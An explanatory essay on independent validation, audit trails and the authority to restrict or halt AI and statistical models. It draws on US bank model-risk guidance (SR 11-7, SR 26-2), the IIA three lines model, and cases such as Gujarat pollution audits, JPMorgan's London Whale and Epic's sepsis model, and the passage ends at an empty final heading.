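# Independent Challenge and Audit of AI Systems: Separate Validators, Audit Trails and the Power to Halt

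## Who builds, who validates and who audits

Organisations use computer models, including AI systems, to decide or help decide who gets a loan and which insurance claims to investigate. The people who build such a system usually test it too, and they usually want it to go into use. Independent challenge means that someone else, with nothing to gain from approval, also reviews the system. One form of review, validation, tests whether the system works for its owner's intended use. The other, audit, checks whether the organisation's controls on the system, including validation, exist and work. Both are of little use without records to check and someone who can limit or stop the system when the findings are bad.

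Most of the working vocabulary comes from US banking and US government audit. The banking vocabulary starts with *Model Validation* (2000), a nine-page bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, on the risks of relying on financial models that nobody had validated or tested properly. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, which also covered how banks develop, use and govern models. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, notes that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and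 excludes generative and agentic AI (roughly, systems that produce text or images, and systems that carry out tasks on their own). The government audit text is *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO drew it up after a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofit groups, and wrote it for both the agencies that run AI systems and the auditors who check them.

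### A model that suspends benefit payments

A hypothetical public benefits agency uses a model to screen the 200,000 claims it receives each year. The model flags 8,000 of them as suspect, and a flag suspends payment. The team that built the model says that something really was wrong with 60% of the flagged claims.

So far, the estimate that 60% of the model's flags are correct comes only from people who want the model in use. If they are right, 4,800 flags a year hit a bad claim and 3,200 hit a good one, so about sixty claimants a week lose their payment through no fault of their own. If the true figure is 40%, the two numbers swap. The 60% also covers only flagged claims. The builder could report the same figure whether the agency received 5,000 bad claims a year and the model found nearly all of them, or it received 50,000 and the model missed nine in ten.

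Bank supervisors call the danger here model risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve defined it as the chance that a decision does harm because the model output behind it was incorrect or misused. The definition in SR 26-2 covers only adverse financial consequences. The older wording suits a benefits agency better, because the worst consequence falls on a claimant who cannot pay the rent, and it may never show up in the agency's accounts. The depth of review should depend on the model's materiality, which is how much depends on its output. A model that sorts the agency's incoming mail needs far less review than one that stops people's payments.

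### From design to retirement

The builder is the agency's data team, which designed and trained the model. If the agency had bought the model, the vendor and the agency staff who configured it would both be builders. The owner is the payments division, which uses the flags and answers for the results.

During design, the owner states what the model is for, and the builder chooses data and a method to suit. The statement matters because the same code can serve two quite different purposes. A model with 60% accuracy could be very useful for ordering claims for a caseworker to read, but that accuracy would be much harder to justify if the model cut off payments. Whoever reviews the system later has to judge it against the stated purpose, so a vague statement makes the review vague too.

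The builder tests the model first, using claims it was not trained on. A validator then tests whether the model works for its stated purpose and reports where it does not. The validator is a reviewer with no stake in approval, either from another unit of the agency or from outside it. For the benefits model, the validator might draw a few hundred flagged claims, ask experienced caseworkers to decide each one afresh, and check whether the result is close to 60%.

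Approval is a management decision. The owner asks for it, and a senior manager or a committee considers the validator's report before giving or refusing it. Organisations differ on whether the validator can block a release at this point or only advise against it.

Once the model is in use, the owner runs it day to day, the builder maintains it, and somebody has to compare its flags with what later turned out to be true of the claims. The supervisors call this comparison outcomes analysis. It is hard for the benefits agency because claimants who wrongly lose money tend to appeal, while nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received, so wrongful losses are more likely to come to light than wrongful payments.

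When the model changes, the validator reviews it again. Suppose the builder lowers the score at which the model raises a flag, and flags rise from 8,000 to 12,000 a year. The edit may be a single line of code, but it suspends 4,000 more payments. In the news release for its first bulletin, the OCC (2000) wanted developers and users to be able to change code "only upon review and approval by an independent party". The owner can also change the system without touching the code, by using it for a different kind of benefit.

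When a model is retired, the owner switches it off and the agency keeps the records, because a claimant may still contest a suspension from two years earlier. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks to keep recently retired models in their inventory, along with all models in use or under development.

Auditors have no fixed place in this sequence. The internal auditor works for the agency but reports to its board, and can examine any step at any time. The outside auditor comes from another organisation, such as a government audit office or an accounting firm.

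### Validation and audit

Validators examine the model, and auditors examine the organisation around it, including the validators. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies made a similar distinction in SR 26-2, under which internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff carry out its policies. Internal audit generally does not repeat the work of development or validation.

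At the benefits agency, the validator checks whether 60% of the flags are correct and whether that is accurate enough to justify stopping payments. The auditor checks whether anyone other than the builder tested the 60% figure before launch, and whether that person had the skill and data to do it. If the validator reported that the model does badly on claims from self-employed people, the auditor asks what the owner did about it and when.

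An auditor also checks separately whether a control exists and whether it operated. Suppose the agency has a rule that every change to the model goes to the validator first. The auditor can confirm that this control exists by reading the rule, and can check that it operated by comparing the changes made with the reviews on file. If the builder made five changes last year and the files hold only three reviews, the control did not operate as required. Five reviews would not be enough either if two were dated after the changes went live.

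Validation and audit can give opposite results. An excellent model may fail its audit because nobody tested it before release and the agency was lucky that it worked. A model may also pass its audit while 3,200 people a year wrongly lose their payments. In that case, the auditor may find that the validator tested the model well and reported the 60% plainly, and that a senior manager read the report and signed it. Every control worked, but management decided that the harm was tolerable. A clean audit of the controls is evidence that management knew what it was approving, but it doesn't show whether management should have approved it.

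Not everyone uses these words this strictly. GAO's framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, with procedures for auditors in each area, so an auditor who follows it also examines how well the system performs. Writers on AI often call any outside test of a model an audit, including tests that a bank would call validation. When a report is called an audit, readers may want to find out whether the auditors tested the system themselves or checked that someone else had.

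### The three lines

Many organisations divide these duties according to the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The current version, a Statement of Position dated 8 July 2026, replaces a 2020 position paper that the IIA updated in September 2024. The core structure has stayed the same, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary for an accounting firm's clients.

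The first line is management, meaning the people who do the work, own the risk, and design and operate the controls. The second line consists of specialists, in risk or compliance for example, who support, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it reviews. It mainly provides assurance, which the IIA defines in its introduction to the new version as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management, compliance and controls. An assurance level is the stated degree of assurance. In its 2024 paper, the IIA distinguished limited from reasonable assurance, depending on the nature, timing and extent of the auditor's procedures.

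In the benefits agency, the data team, which builds the system, and the payments division, which owns it, both belong to the first line. The validator normally sits in the second line and the internal auditor in the third. The outside auditor is in none of them, and the IIA puts external assurance providers in a separate category in its 2024 paper. The IIA explains in the same paper that the lines are roles and that all of them operate at the same time, although the word "line" can suggest a queue in which each party waits for the one before.

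Validators are second-line staff, which makes them part of management. In 2024 the IIA described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. In its milder account of the 2026 version, second-line roles often have some separation from daily operations. Either way, a validator with no personal stake in the model may share a boss and a budget with people who have one. Internal auditors are independent of management, but an individual auditor can still be too close to a system. The IIA considers it typically sufficient for auditors to wait at least 12 months before giving assurance on a process they were responsible for. A data scientist who leaves the benefits team for internal audit in January should therefore not audit the model until the following January at the earliest.

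Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, a commentary on the 2026 version, complains that the second line now takes in almost anyone. The IIA's 2013 version gave six examples of second-line functions, including compliance, quality and inspection, but the new one gives none. An IT quality assurance team also provides "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", and so, arguably, does a production supervisor. Marks would have preferred to reserve the second line for people who provide assurance and report to management. That narrower description fits a validator but not a risk adviser who helps the payments division choose a threshold.

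The complaint matters in practice because the benefits agency could label the data team's own quality tester "second line" and stay within the IIA's wording without having a real validator. The bank supervisors' term, "effective challenge", is harder to satisfy by relabelling because it means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes.

### The audit trail

Validators and auditors outside the building team depend on written records and system logs. An audit trail is the set of records that let someone other than the builder reconstruct what a system did, which version was running, and who approved or changed the system.

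An audit trail records particular events, whereas ordinary documentation describes the model in general. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. If a claimant's payment stopped on 3 March, an auditor could learn from such documentation how the model scores claims. The auditor would need the audit trail to find the data the model had on this claim that day, the score it produced, the version running, the threshold in force and the name of the manager who approved that threshold in February. Without those records, the auditor has to take the builder's word for what happened.

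### Restricting and halting

When a review reveals a serious problem, the builder may be able to repair the model, but management has to decide what the model does in the meantime. One option is to restrict the model, which means letting it run only within stated limits. The benefits agency could require a caseworker to confirm each flag before payment stops, or it could confine the model to one type of benefit. Restrictions can also be used when no failure has occurred. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention limits on use as a suitable control when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete.

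Halting a system means refusing its release, or suspending or withdrawing it once it is in use. In the benefits example, a halted model no longer flags claims, so the agency has to screen them in some other way or pay them unscreened for a time. Halting the model does not restart the payments its flags have already suspended. Someone at the agency has to decide separately to restart them, and until then the affected claimants go unpaid.

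## Why the reviewer should not be the builder

The benefits agency's data team has tested its model and says that 60% of the flags are correct. The agency needs a good reason to commission a second test by someone else, because it will cost money and delay the launch, and the tester will start out knowing less about the model than the team does.

The usual case for separating the reviewer from the builder is that builders gain when a model goes into use, tend to overlook in testing what they overlooked in design, and hold most of the evidence about the model. A reviewer therefore has to be able to question the builder, run separate tests and delay a release.

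### The case for a separate reviewer

Suppose the data team has spent a year on the benefits model. If it launches, the team has a success to show and probably a budget for the next project. This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because testing a model involves dozens of small decisions, such as which months of claims to use and whether a doubtful claim counts as bad. If the first test puts accuracy at 45%, the team will look hard for a mistake, but if it comes out at 60%, they will probably accept it. The final figure would then be too high, even though the team could defend each decision on its own.

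Someone without that stake therefore has to question the decisions, asking, for example, why the December claims are missing, whether there were earlier test runs, and what they showed. The reviewer also needs a right to an answer, because a builder can easily put off an awkward question until after the launch.

A builder with nothing to gain would still miss errors. Suppose the data team counted a flag as correct whenever the claimant did not appeal. Some people don't appeal because they are ill or did not understand the letter, and the team would count their flags as correct too. Testing on new claims would not expose the mistake if the team scored them by the same rule.

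Suppose a model contains 100 errors and the builder finds 70. A second reviewer who also catches 70% of errors, and whose misses are unrelated to the builder's, would find 21 of the remaining 30 and leave 9. A reviewer who reuses the builder's data, definitions and test scripts might find the same 70 and leave all 30. Most reviewers fall between these two cases, since they often had the same training as the builder. To leave closer to 9 errors, a reviewer has to test independently, using a separate sample and a separate definition of a bad claim. The caseworkers who decide flagged claims from scratch for the agency's validator provide both.

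The builder knows the model best and will find many faults faster than any outsider could. For example, the data team may be the only people who remember that a data field changed its meaning two years ago. This is a good reason to have the builder test first and then explain the model to the validator. It is a weaker reason to let the builder test alone, because the mistake about appeals comes from something the team thinks it knows.

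The builder also controls the evidence. The data team holds the training data and the logs, chooses which results go into its report, and can tell a reviewer that one more test would take a month. AI companies are in a similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on non-public information.

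A reviewer who can only ask questions and run tests has to work with whatever the builder provides. If the reviewer can also delay the release until the evidence is complete, the builder has a reason to supply what is missing. The reviewer also needs this power when the evidence is unfavorable, because the owner usually wants the model in use as much as the builder does.

Builders have some cause to complain when a release is delayed. If the 60% is right, a six-week delay makes the agency pay about 550 bad claims it could have stopped, while about 370 people with good claims keep their payments for longer. If the true figure is 40%, those numbers swap. The agency therefore can't work out the effect of the delay until someone has tested the figure. When waiting is clearly too expensive, the agency can restrict the model in the meantime.

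### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Of the three cases from those industries that follow, only the first is a randomised experiment. The other two are single episodes that became well known because something went wrong, so they can show how a failure happened but not how often.

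In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the regulator.

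Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

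The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

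Late in the second year, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system too. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it. The repeat readings put 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

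Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the difference between the systems. These firms evidently could measure pollution properly, and whether they reported it honestly depended on the terms of the job.

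About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen wastewater uses up, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment elsewhere. The legal limit was 30 and the average was 191, so a plant could cut its pollution by that much and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

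Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. According to the regulator's own files, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to threaten or force a shutdown. This is about the closest the experiment comes to evidence for the power to halt, but the researchers did not randomise the penalties.

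The experiment tested whether reviewers report honestly when they depend on the party under review. Under the old system they mostly didn't, which strongly supports the claim that a stake in approval distorts findings. Plants in both groups used outside auditors, so the experiment did not compare self-review with outside review. It also has little bearing on blind spots, because measuring particles in a chimney follows a standard procedure and leaves much less room for judgement than testing a model.

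The results also support a common objection to separation: the people under review can capture the reviewer. This was normal in Gujarat, despite the certificates and the rotation rule. If the benefits agency hired an outside consultancy to validate its model but let the data team choose and pay the firm, it would recreate Gujarat's old system. For much the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop AI companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

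The four changes made in Gujarat remedied capture, at least for two years. Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because they introduced them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The researchers also warn that the staff who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

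### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The press called these the London Whale trades. According to The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*, the bank's chief investment office had increased its holdings of these derivatives from $4 billion in 2008 to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012.

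The office measured the risk with a value-at-risk (VaR) model, which estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, it should lose more than that on about one day in twenty. Banks commonly set limits on VaR, so changing the model can matter as much as changing the portfolio. If a trader is at a VaR limit of $100 million and a new model measures the same positions at $50 million, the trader can roughly double them without breaching the limit.

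JPMorgan brought in a new VaR model for the office that cut the calculated risk by half overnight. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later looked into how the model was developed, and *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, from the investment website Insider Monkey, summarizes the subcommittee's report. The analyst who rewrote the model worked for the traders instead of the risk managers, had never built a VaR model before, and was "under a lot of pressure". He then operated the model himself, and its calculations depended on someone uploading trading data by hand every day. The subcommittee described parts of the model as flawed and untested.

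In its own report in January 2013, the bank partly blamed a spreadsheet. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) recounts that an error in one formula lowered the result of the VaR calculation. The lower figure gave the traders more room to trade, so the people closest to the model had little reason to look for the error. If the error had doubled the figure instead, the traders would have had less room and good reason to demand a check.

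A risk committee approved the model, according to the business magazine CFO's summary of the bank's report. But the office's own risk committee met infrequently, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built their positions. Some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already described the office's judgement, execution and escalation as poor.

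Supervisors outside the bank did no better. SR 11-7, with its call for effective challenge, had been in force since April 2011. According to an order of the SEC, the US securities regulator, JPMorgan first disclosed a loss, of about $2 billion, more than a year later, on 10 May 2012. In its quarterly report at the time, the bank described its disclosure controls as effective. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the subcommittee criticised the OCC, the bank's regulator, for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades. A critic quoted in The Hill complained that 65 regulators worked at JPMorgan's sites and still did not notice or stop the trades.

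The London Whale case is evidence for separating the builder from the reviewer, but also evidence that reviewers fail. The analyst built the model for people who would benefit from a low number, lacked the experience to see its flaws, and ran it afterwards. But appointing a different reviewer would have changed little if that person felt unable to refuse approval. This is why the supervisors' term covers only objective, informed people who can bring about changes.

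Involving so many people can also dilute responsibility. The builder may check less carefully because a validator will look at the model later, and the validator may assume that the builder has checked the basics. In the earlier example, a builder who found 70 of 100 errors left 30. If the builder relaxes and finds only 40, a reviewer who still catches 70% of the rest will leave 18, fewer than the 30 left without a reviewer. If both relax and each catches only 40% of the errors left to find, they leave 36, more than the careful builder left alone.

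The accounts of the London Whale are consistent with this kind of dilution but do not show that it happened. They attribute the analyst's errors to pressure and inexperience, and none suggests that he took less care because a committee would review his work. An organisation can guard against dilution by holding the owner accountable for the results and the reviewer accountable for the quality of the review, so that neither can use the other's signature as an excuse.

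It is hard to tell how much of the $6.2 billion a better review would have saved. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, said that the trading operation had "ignored limits on risk-taking", and traders who ignore limits might have ignored an accurate VaR as well. Nobody knows how many banks let traders' staff build risk models in 2012 without serious trouble. The rush to finish the model is evidence against the complaint that reviews take too long, but it is weak evidence because nobody has shown what a few more weeks would have caught.

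### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems got good results when it tested its own sepsis model, but outside researchers got worse ones. Epic, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such a model with its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, based on studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

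In 2021, three years after the release, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation with much worse results. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives their figures as an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88 of every 100 alerts were false alarms. The meta-analysis later combined three outside studies, covering about 920,000 patients or hospital stays in total, and found an AUROC of 0.65.

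The average hides large differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside results for the first version that range from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The best result equals the top of Epic's own range. So Epic may well have measured correctly at its three sites, and the gap does not prove dishonesty.

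The design was probably part of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the first version may have done badly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model that reacts to the order can score well in a test without giving the doctor any new information. They also mention that the developer had compared the model's predictions with non-clinical labels instead of clinical signs of sepsis.

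An outsider who repeated Epic's tests at the same sites, with the same labels, would probably have got the same numbers. The outside researchers learned more because they used different patients and a different definition of the outcome. The case is therefore stronger evidence for independent testing than for distrusting builders, and a hospital can do that testing with its own records.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed the earlier concerns about method and that hospitals could tune to their own past data. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same systems. This time, the results supported the builder's figures. Epic's ability to repair its own model lends some weight to the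 objection that the builder knows most.

The independent test was still worth doing, because hospitals could not have learned its findings from Epic's summary figure. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its setting from another could therefore miss far more patients than it expected, or overload its staff with alerts. Even at each health system's own setting, between 74% and 87% of the patients who set off the alarm did not have sepsis.

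These researchers depended on the builder, Epic, in one respect. They followed its recommendation to leave out scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count was available yet, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Wong, Currey and colleagues disclose this and warn hospitals that such patients may have no reliable score before sepsis sets in. A reader who saw only the AUROC would not know that the model had been no help to these patients.

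They also tested the model while doctors were receiving its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to the new version, so the effect was probably small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals relied on them for patient care.

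Outside researchers can question a vendor and test its product, but they can't withdraw it. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the critical study. Some of them may have had good reason, since the model worked well in certain hospitals. A hospital can find out whether the model works well there only by testing it on its own patients, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

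## Giving the reviewer independence, skill and authority: SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement

Once the benefits agency decides that someone outside the data team will test its model, it has to appoint a validator who can reject the model and enforce that decision. Whether they can do so depends on who they report to, what their pay is based on, who helps them, and what happens when the payments division disagrees.

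In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A reviewer needs all three. The data team's lead developer understands the model and has influence with management, but wants it launched. A retired statistics professor may have the skill and no stake in the launch, but the payments division can ignore her report. The agency's deputy head can stop a launch, but can't tell from a table of test results whether to do so.

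### Reporting line and pay

The Federal Reserve expected people to have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they were further removed from its development and when pay and corporate culture supported them. The agency could have the validator report to the head of data, the head of payments, or someone who isn't responsible for a launch, such as a chief risk officer.

The payments division has to live with the model's mistakes, which is a reason to choose its head. But the Federal Reserve warned that users are less likely to question a model's result when it favours them, as the halved risk figure did at JPMorgan. The payments division would probably complain more if the model missed bad claims, which cost the division money, than if it stopped good ones.

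The validator and the data team will share a boss at some level. It helps if that boss is senior and answers for wrongful suspensions as well as savings.

The Federal Reserve wanted banks to tie validators' pay to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews were, but it did not explain how to measure either. A bonus for finishing on time encourages validators to approve models quickly, and paying them for each problem they find encourages them to report trivial ones. Gujarat's pollution regulator got better results when it repeated a random share of its auditors' readings and paid the auditors for accuracy. The agency could similarly have a second validator redo one review in five. It should also consider where validators work next, because if they usually move to the data team, they are reviewing the work of a future employer.

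### Staffing

The Federal Reserve asked for reviewers with technical expertise and familiarity with the business that uses the model, but few people have both. A statistician may not know that a claimant who moves in with a relative can still be entitled to the benefit, and a caseworker may not notice that the test claims overlap with the training claims. The agency will probably need both a statistician and a caseworker to review the model.

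Validators also need to be given enough time. If a validator wants caseworkers to decide 400 flagged claims afresh, at 45 minutes each, the job takes 300 hours, or about eight weeks for one person. A validator with two weeks and no caseworkers would have to use the data team's own labels, including the team's mistake about appeals. The Federal Reserve called developers an important source of information about a model, but said reviewers could not rely on them as an objective or sole source.

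A small agency may prefer to hire an outside firm. In that case, SR 11-7 calls for a written scope of work and someone inside the organisation who can understand and evaluate the results. That person also checks that the firm did everything in the scope and follows up the problems it found. Without such a person, the agency might not notice that the firm only summarised the vendor's own tests.

### Authority to escalate, restrict and reject

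In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. It wanted the validators' manager to have enough stature to get problems fixed promptly. It gave the power to restrict a model to "control staff", the risk managers whose duties include managing the validation process. A bank could therefore follow the guidance without giving an individual validator a veto, as long as someone on the control staff could limit the model's use.

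If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If they were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model.

The benefits agency can turn this into a short written rule. The model does not launch without the validator's written opinion, and if that opinion is negative, the model stays off unless the agency head overrules the validator in writing, with reasons. This default matters because it makes the payments division responsible for escalating. If the model instead launched unless the validator escalated in time, a slow committee or a missed meeting would help the payments division.

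Control staff could also grant temporary exceptions to validation procedures, subject to checks such as a deadline for finishing validation and limits on the model's use. The agency might let the model run for 90 days before validation is complete, with a caseworker confirming every flag. If the payments division can renew the exception every 90 days without anyone else's consent, the agency effectively has no validation requirement.

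### Judging independence by actions and outcomes

A bank could do all this on paper and still have a timid validator. The Federal Reserve therefore treated independence as a way to get the incentives right. Separate reporting lines could support independence, but banks were to judge it "by actions and outcomes". The evidence included how full and clear the documentation was, which issues objective reviewers had identified, and what management had done about them.

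Unlike a strict rule about structure, this rule can be met by an agency with only six data scientists. The agency can't afford a validation department, but it can have someone from another project review the benefits model and can point to the changes that person obtained. A large bank with a validation department of 200 would satisfy the structural rule, but it fails this one if its reviewers never get anything changed.

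For the same practical reasons, SR 11-7 allowed developers and users to do some of the validation work, but an independent party had to review that work critically and do further validation work of its own. For example, the data team could test how the model's flags change when a claimant's reported income is slightly wrong, since it already has the code for this. The validator would then read the code, rerun part of the test, and add a test the team had left out, perhaps on claimants who never appeal.

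The Federal Reserve gave internal audit the job of judging the validators. Auditors were to assess the objectivity, competence and standing of the main people involved in validation, and whether those people had the right incentives to find and report deficiencies. The auditors were also to examine outside validators' work as rigorously as in-house work. Audit staff who carried out validation themselves could not help assess the overall framework, because they would have been assessing their own work.

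At the benefits agency, the auditor might discover that the head of payments writes the validator's annual appraisal. This would be a finding even if the current validation report were excellent, because the arrangement could weaken the next one.

### What the agencies changed in 2026

SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge but drops much of the detail about how to achieve it. The style also differs. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance mostly says what banks "should" do, while the three agencies' 2026 guidance mostly describes what "sound practice" involves.

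| Subject | Federal Reserve, SR 11-7 (2011) | Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, "sufficient independence", and the standing and influence to effect change |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | No such rule, but a mention of possible conflicts of interest between development and validation groups |
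| Validators' pay | Should reward good, critical reviews | No counterpart |
| Right to escalate | Explicit authority to challenge and to elevate findings | No explicit authority, only standing and influence |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing and frequency vary with the model and practical constraints |
| Restricting use | Control staff should have the authority | Limits on use are one possible control, with nobody named to impose them |
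| Badly deficient model | The bank should reject it | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
| Internal audit | Checks the framework and the validators, and reports to the board | Where it has a role, generally evaluates whether practices are rigorous and effective |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No mention |

SR 26-2 has only weak versions of SR 11-7's annual review, authority to restrict and instruction to reject, and they would be much less useful to a validator in a dispute. Under SR 11-7, a validator could tell the head of a trading desk that supervisors expected the bank to reject a model this bad. Under SR 26-2, the desk can reply that redevelopment "may be warranted" and put off considering it until the next year.

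The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, calls this a notable shift, though the idea is close to the older rule about actions and outcomes. A bank with an ideal structure can still produce worthless reviews, and the old text was long enough that banks could put a lot of effort into structure. According to Orrick, industry feedback and recent OCC comments indicated that the 2011 guidance was being applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks.

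However, who reviewers answer to affects how rigorous they are. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported far more honestly under the new system, in which plants no longer chose or paid them. This evidence comes from pollution auditing rather than bank validation, but it is stronger than any offered for the view that reviewers work equally well whoever they answer to. A bank that relaxes its separation rules would need another reason to expect candid reviews, and the agencies do not suggest one.

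Orrick advises banks that it may be prudent to revisit policies built around the old expectations, including fixed validation cycles and structural independence requirements. SR 26-2 does not require banks to loosen these policies, and organisations outside banking can still copy the older clauses. The benefits agency could take its rules on escalation and rejection from SR 11-7 and its definition of materiality from SR 26-2, which gives a fuller account that combines how much a decision depends on the model with the model's purpose.

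### Which banks and systems the new guidance covers

The cover letter to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance is most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

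The agencies state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism", even for the largest banks. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from insufficient management of model risk. So an examiner who finds that a bank has no independent validator can't criticise it for departing from SR 26-2. The examiner would have to show that the bank broke a law or that its practice was unsafe or unsound, which is easier after a large loss than before one.

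The definition of a model is also narrower. The agencies now count only "complex" quantitative methods as models, and exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count, because it applied statistical theory, but a bank might now overlook a simple spreadsheet that feeds such a model.

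The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI for a different reason. In another footnote, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models stay in scope, so the guidance would still cover a bank's model that, like the benefits model, scores cases from past data. It would not cover a chatbot that replaced that model and recommended a decision after reading each file, although the agencies say in the footnote that the bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls.

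### Examiners and AI after April 2026

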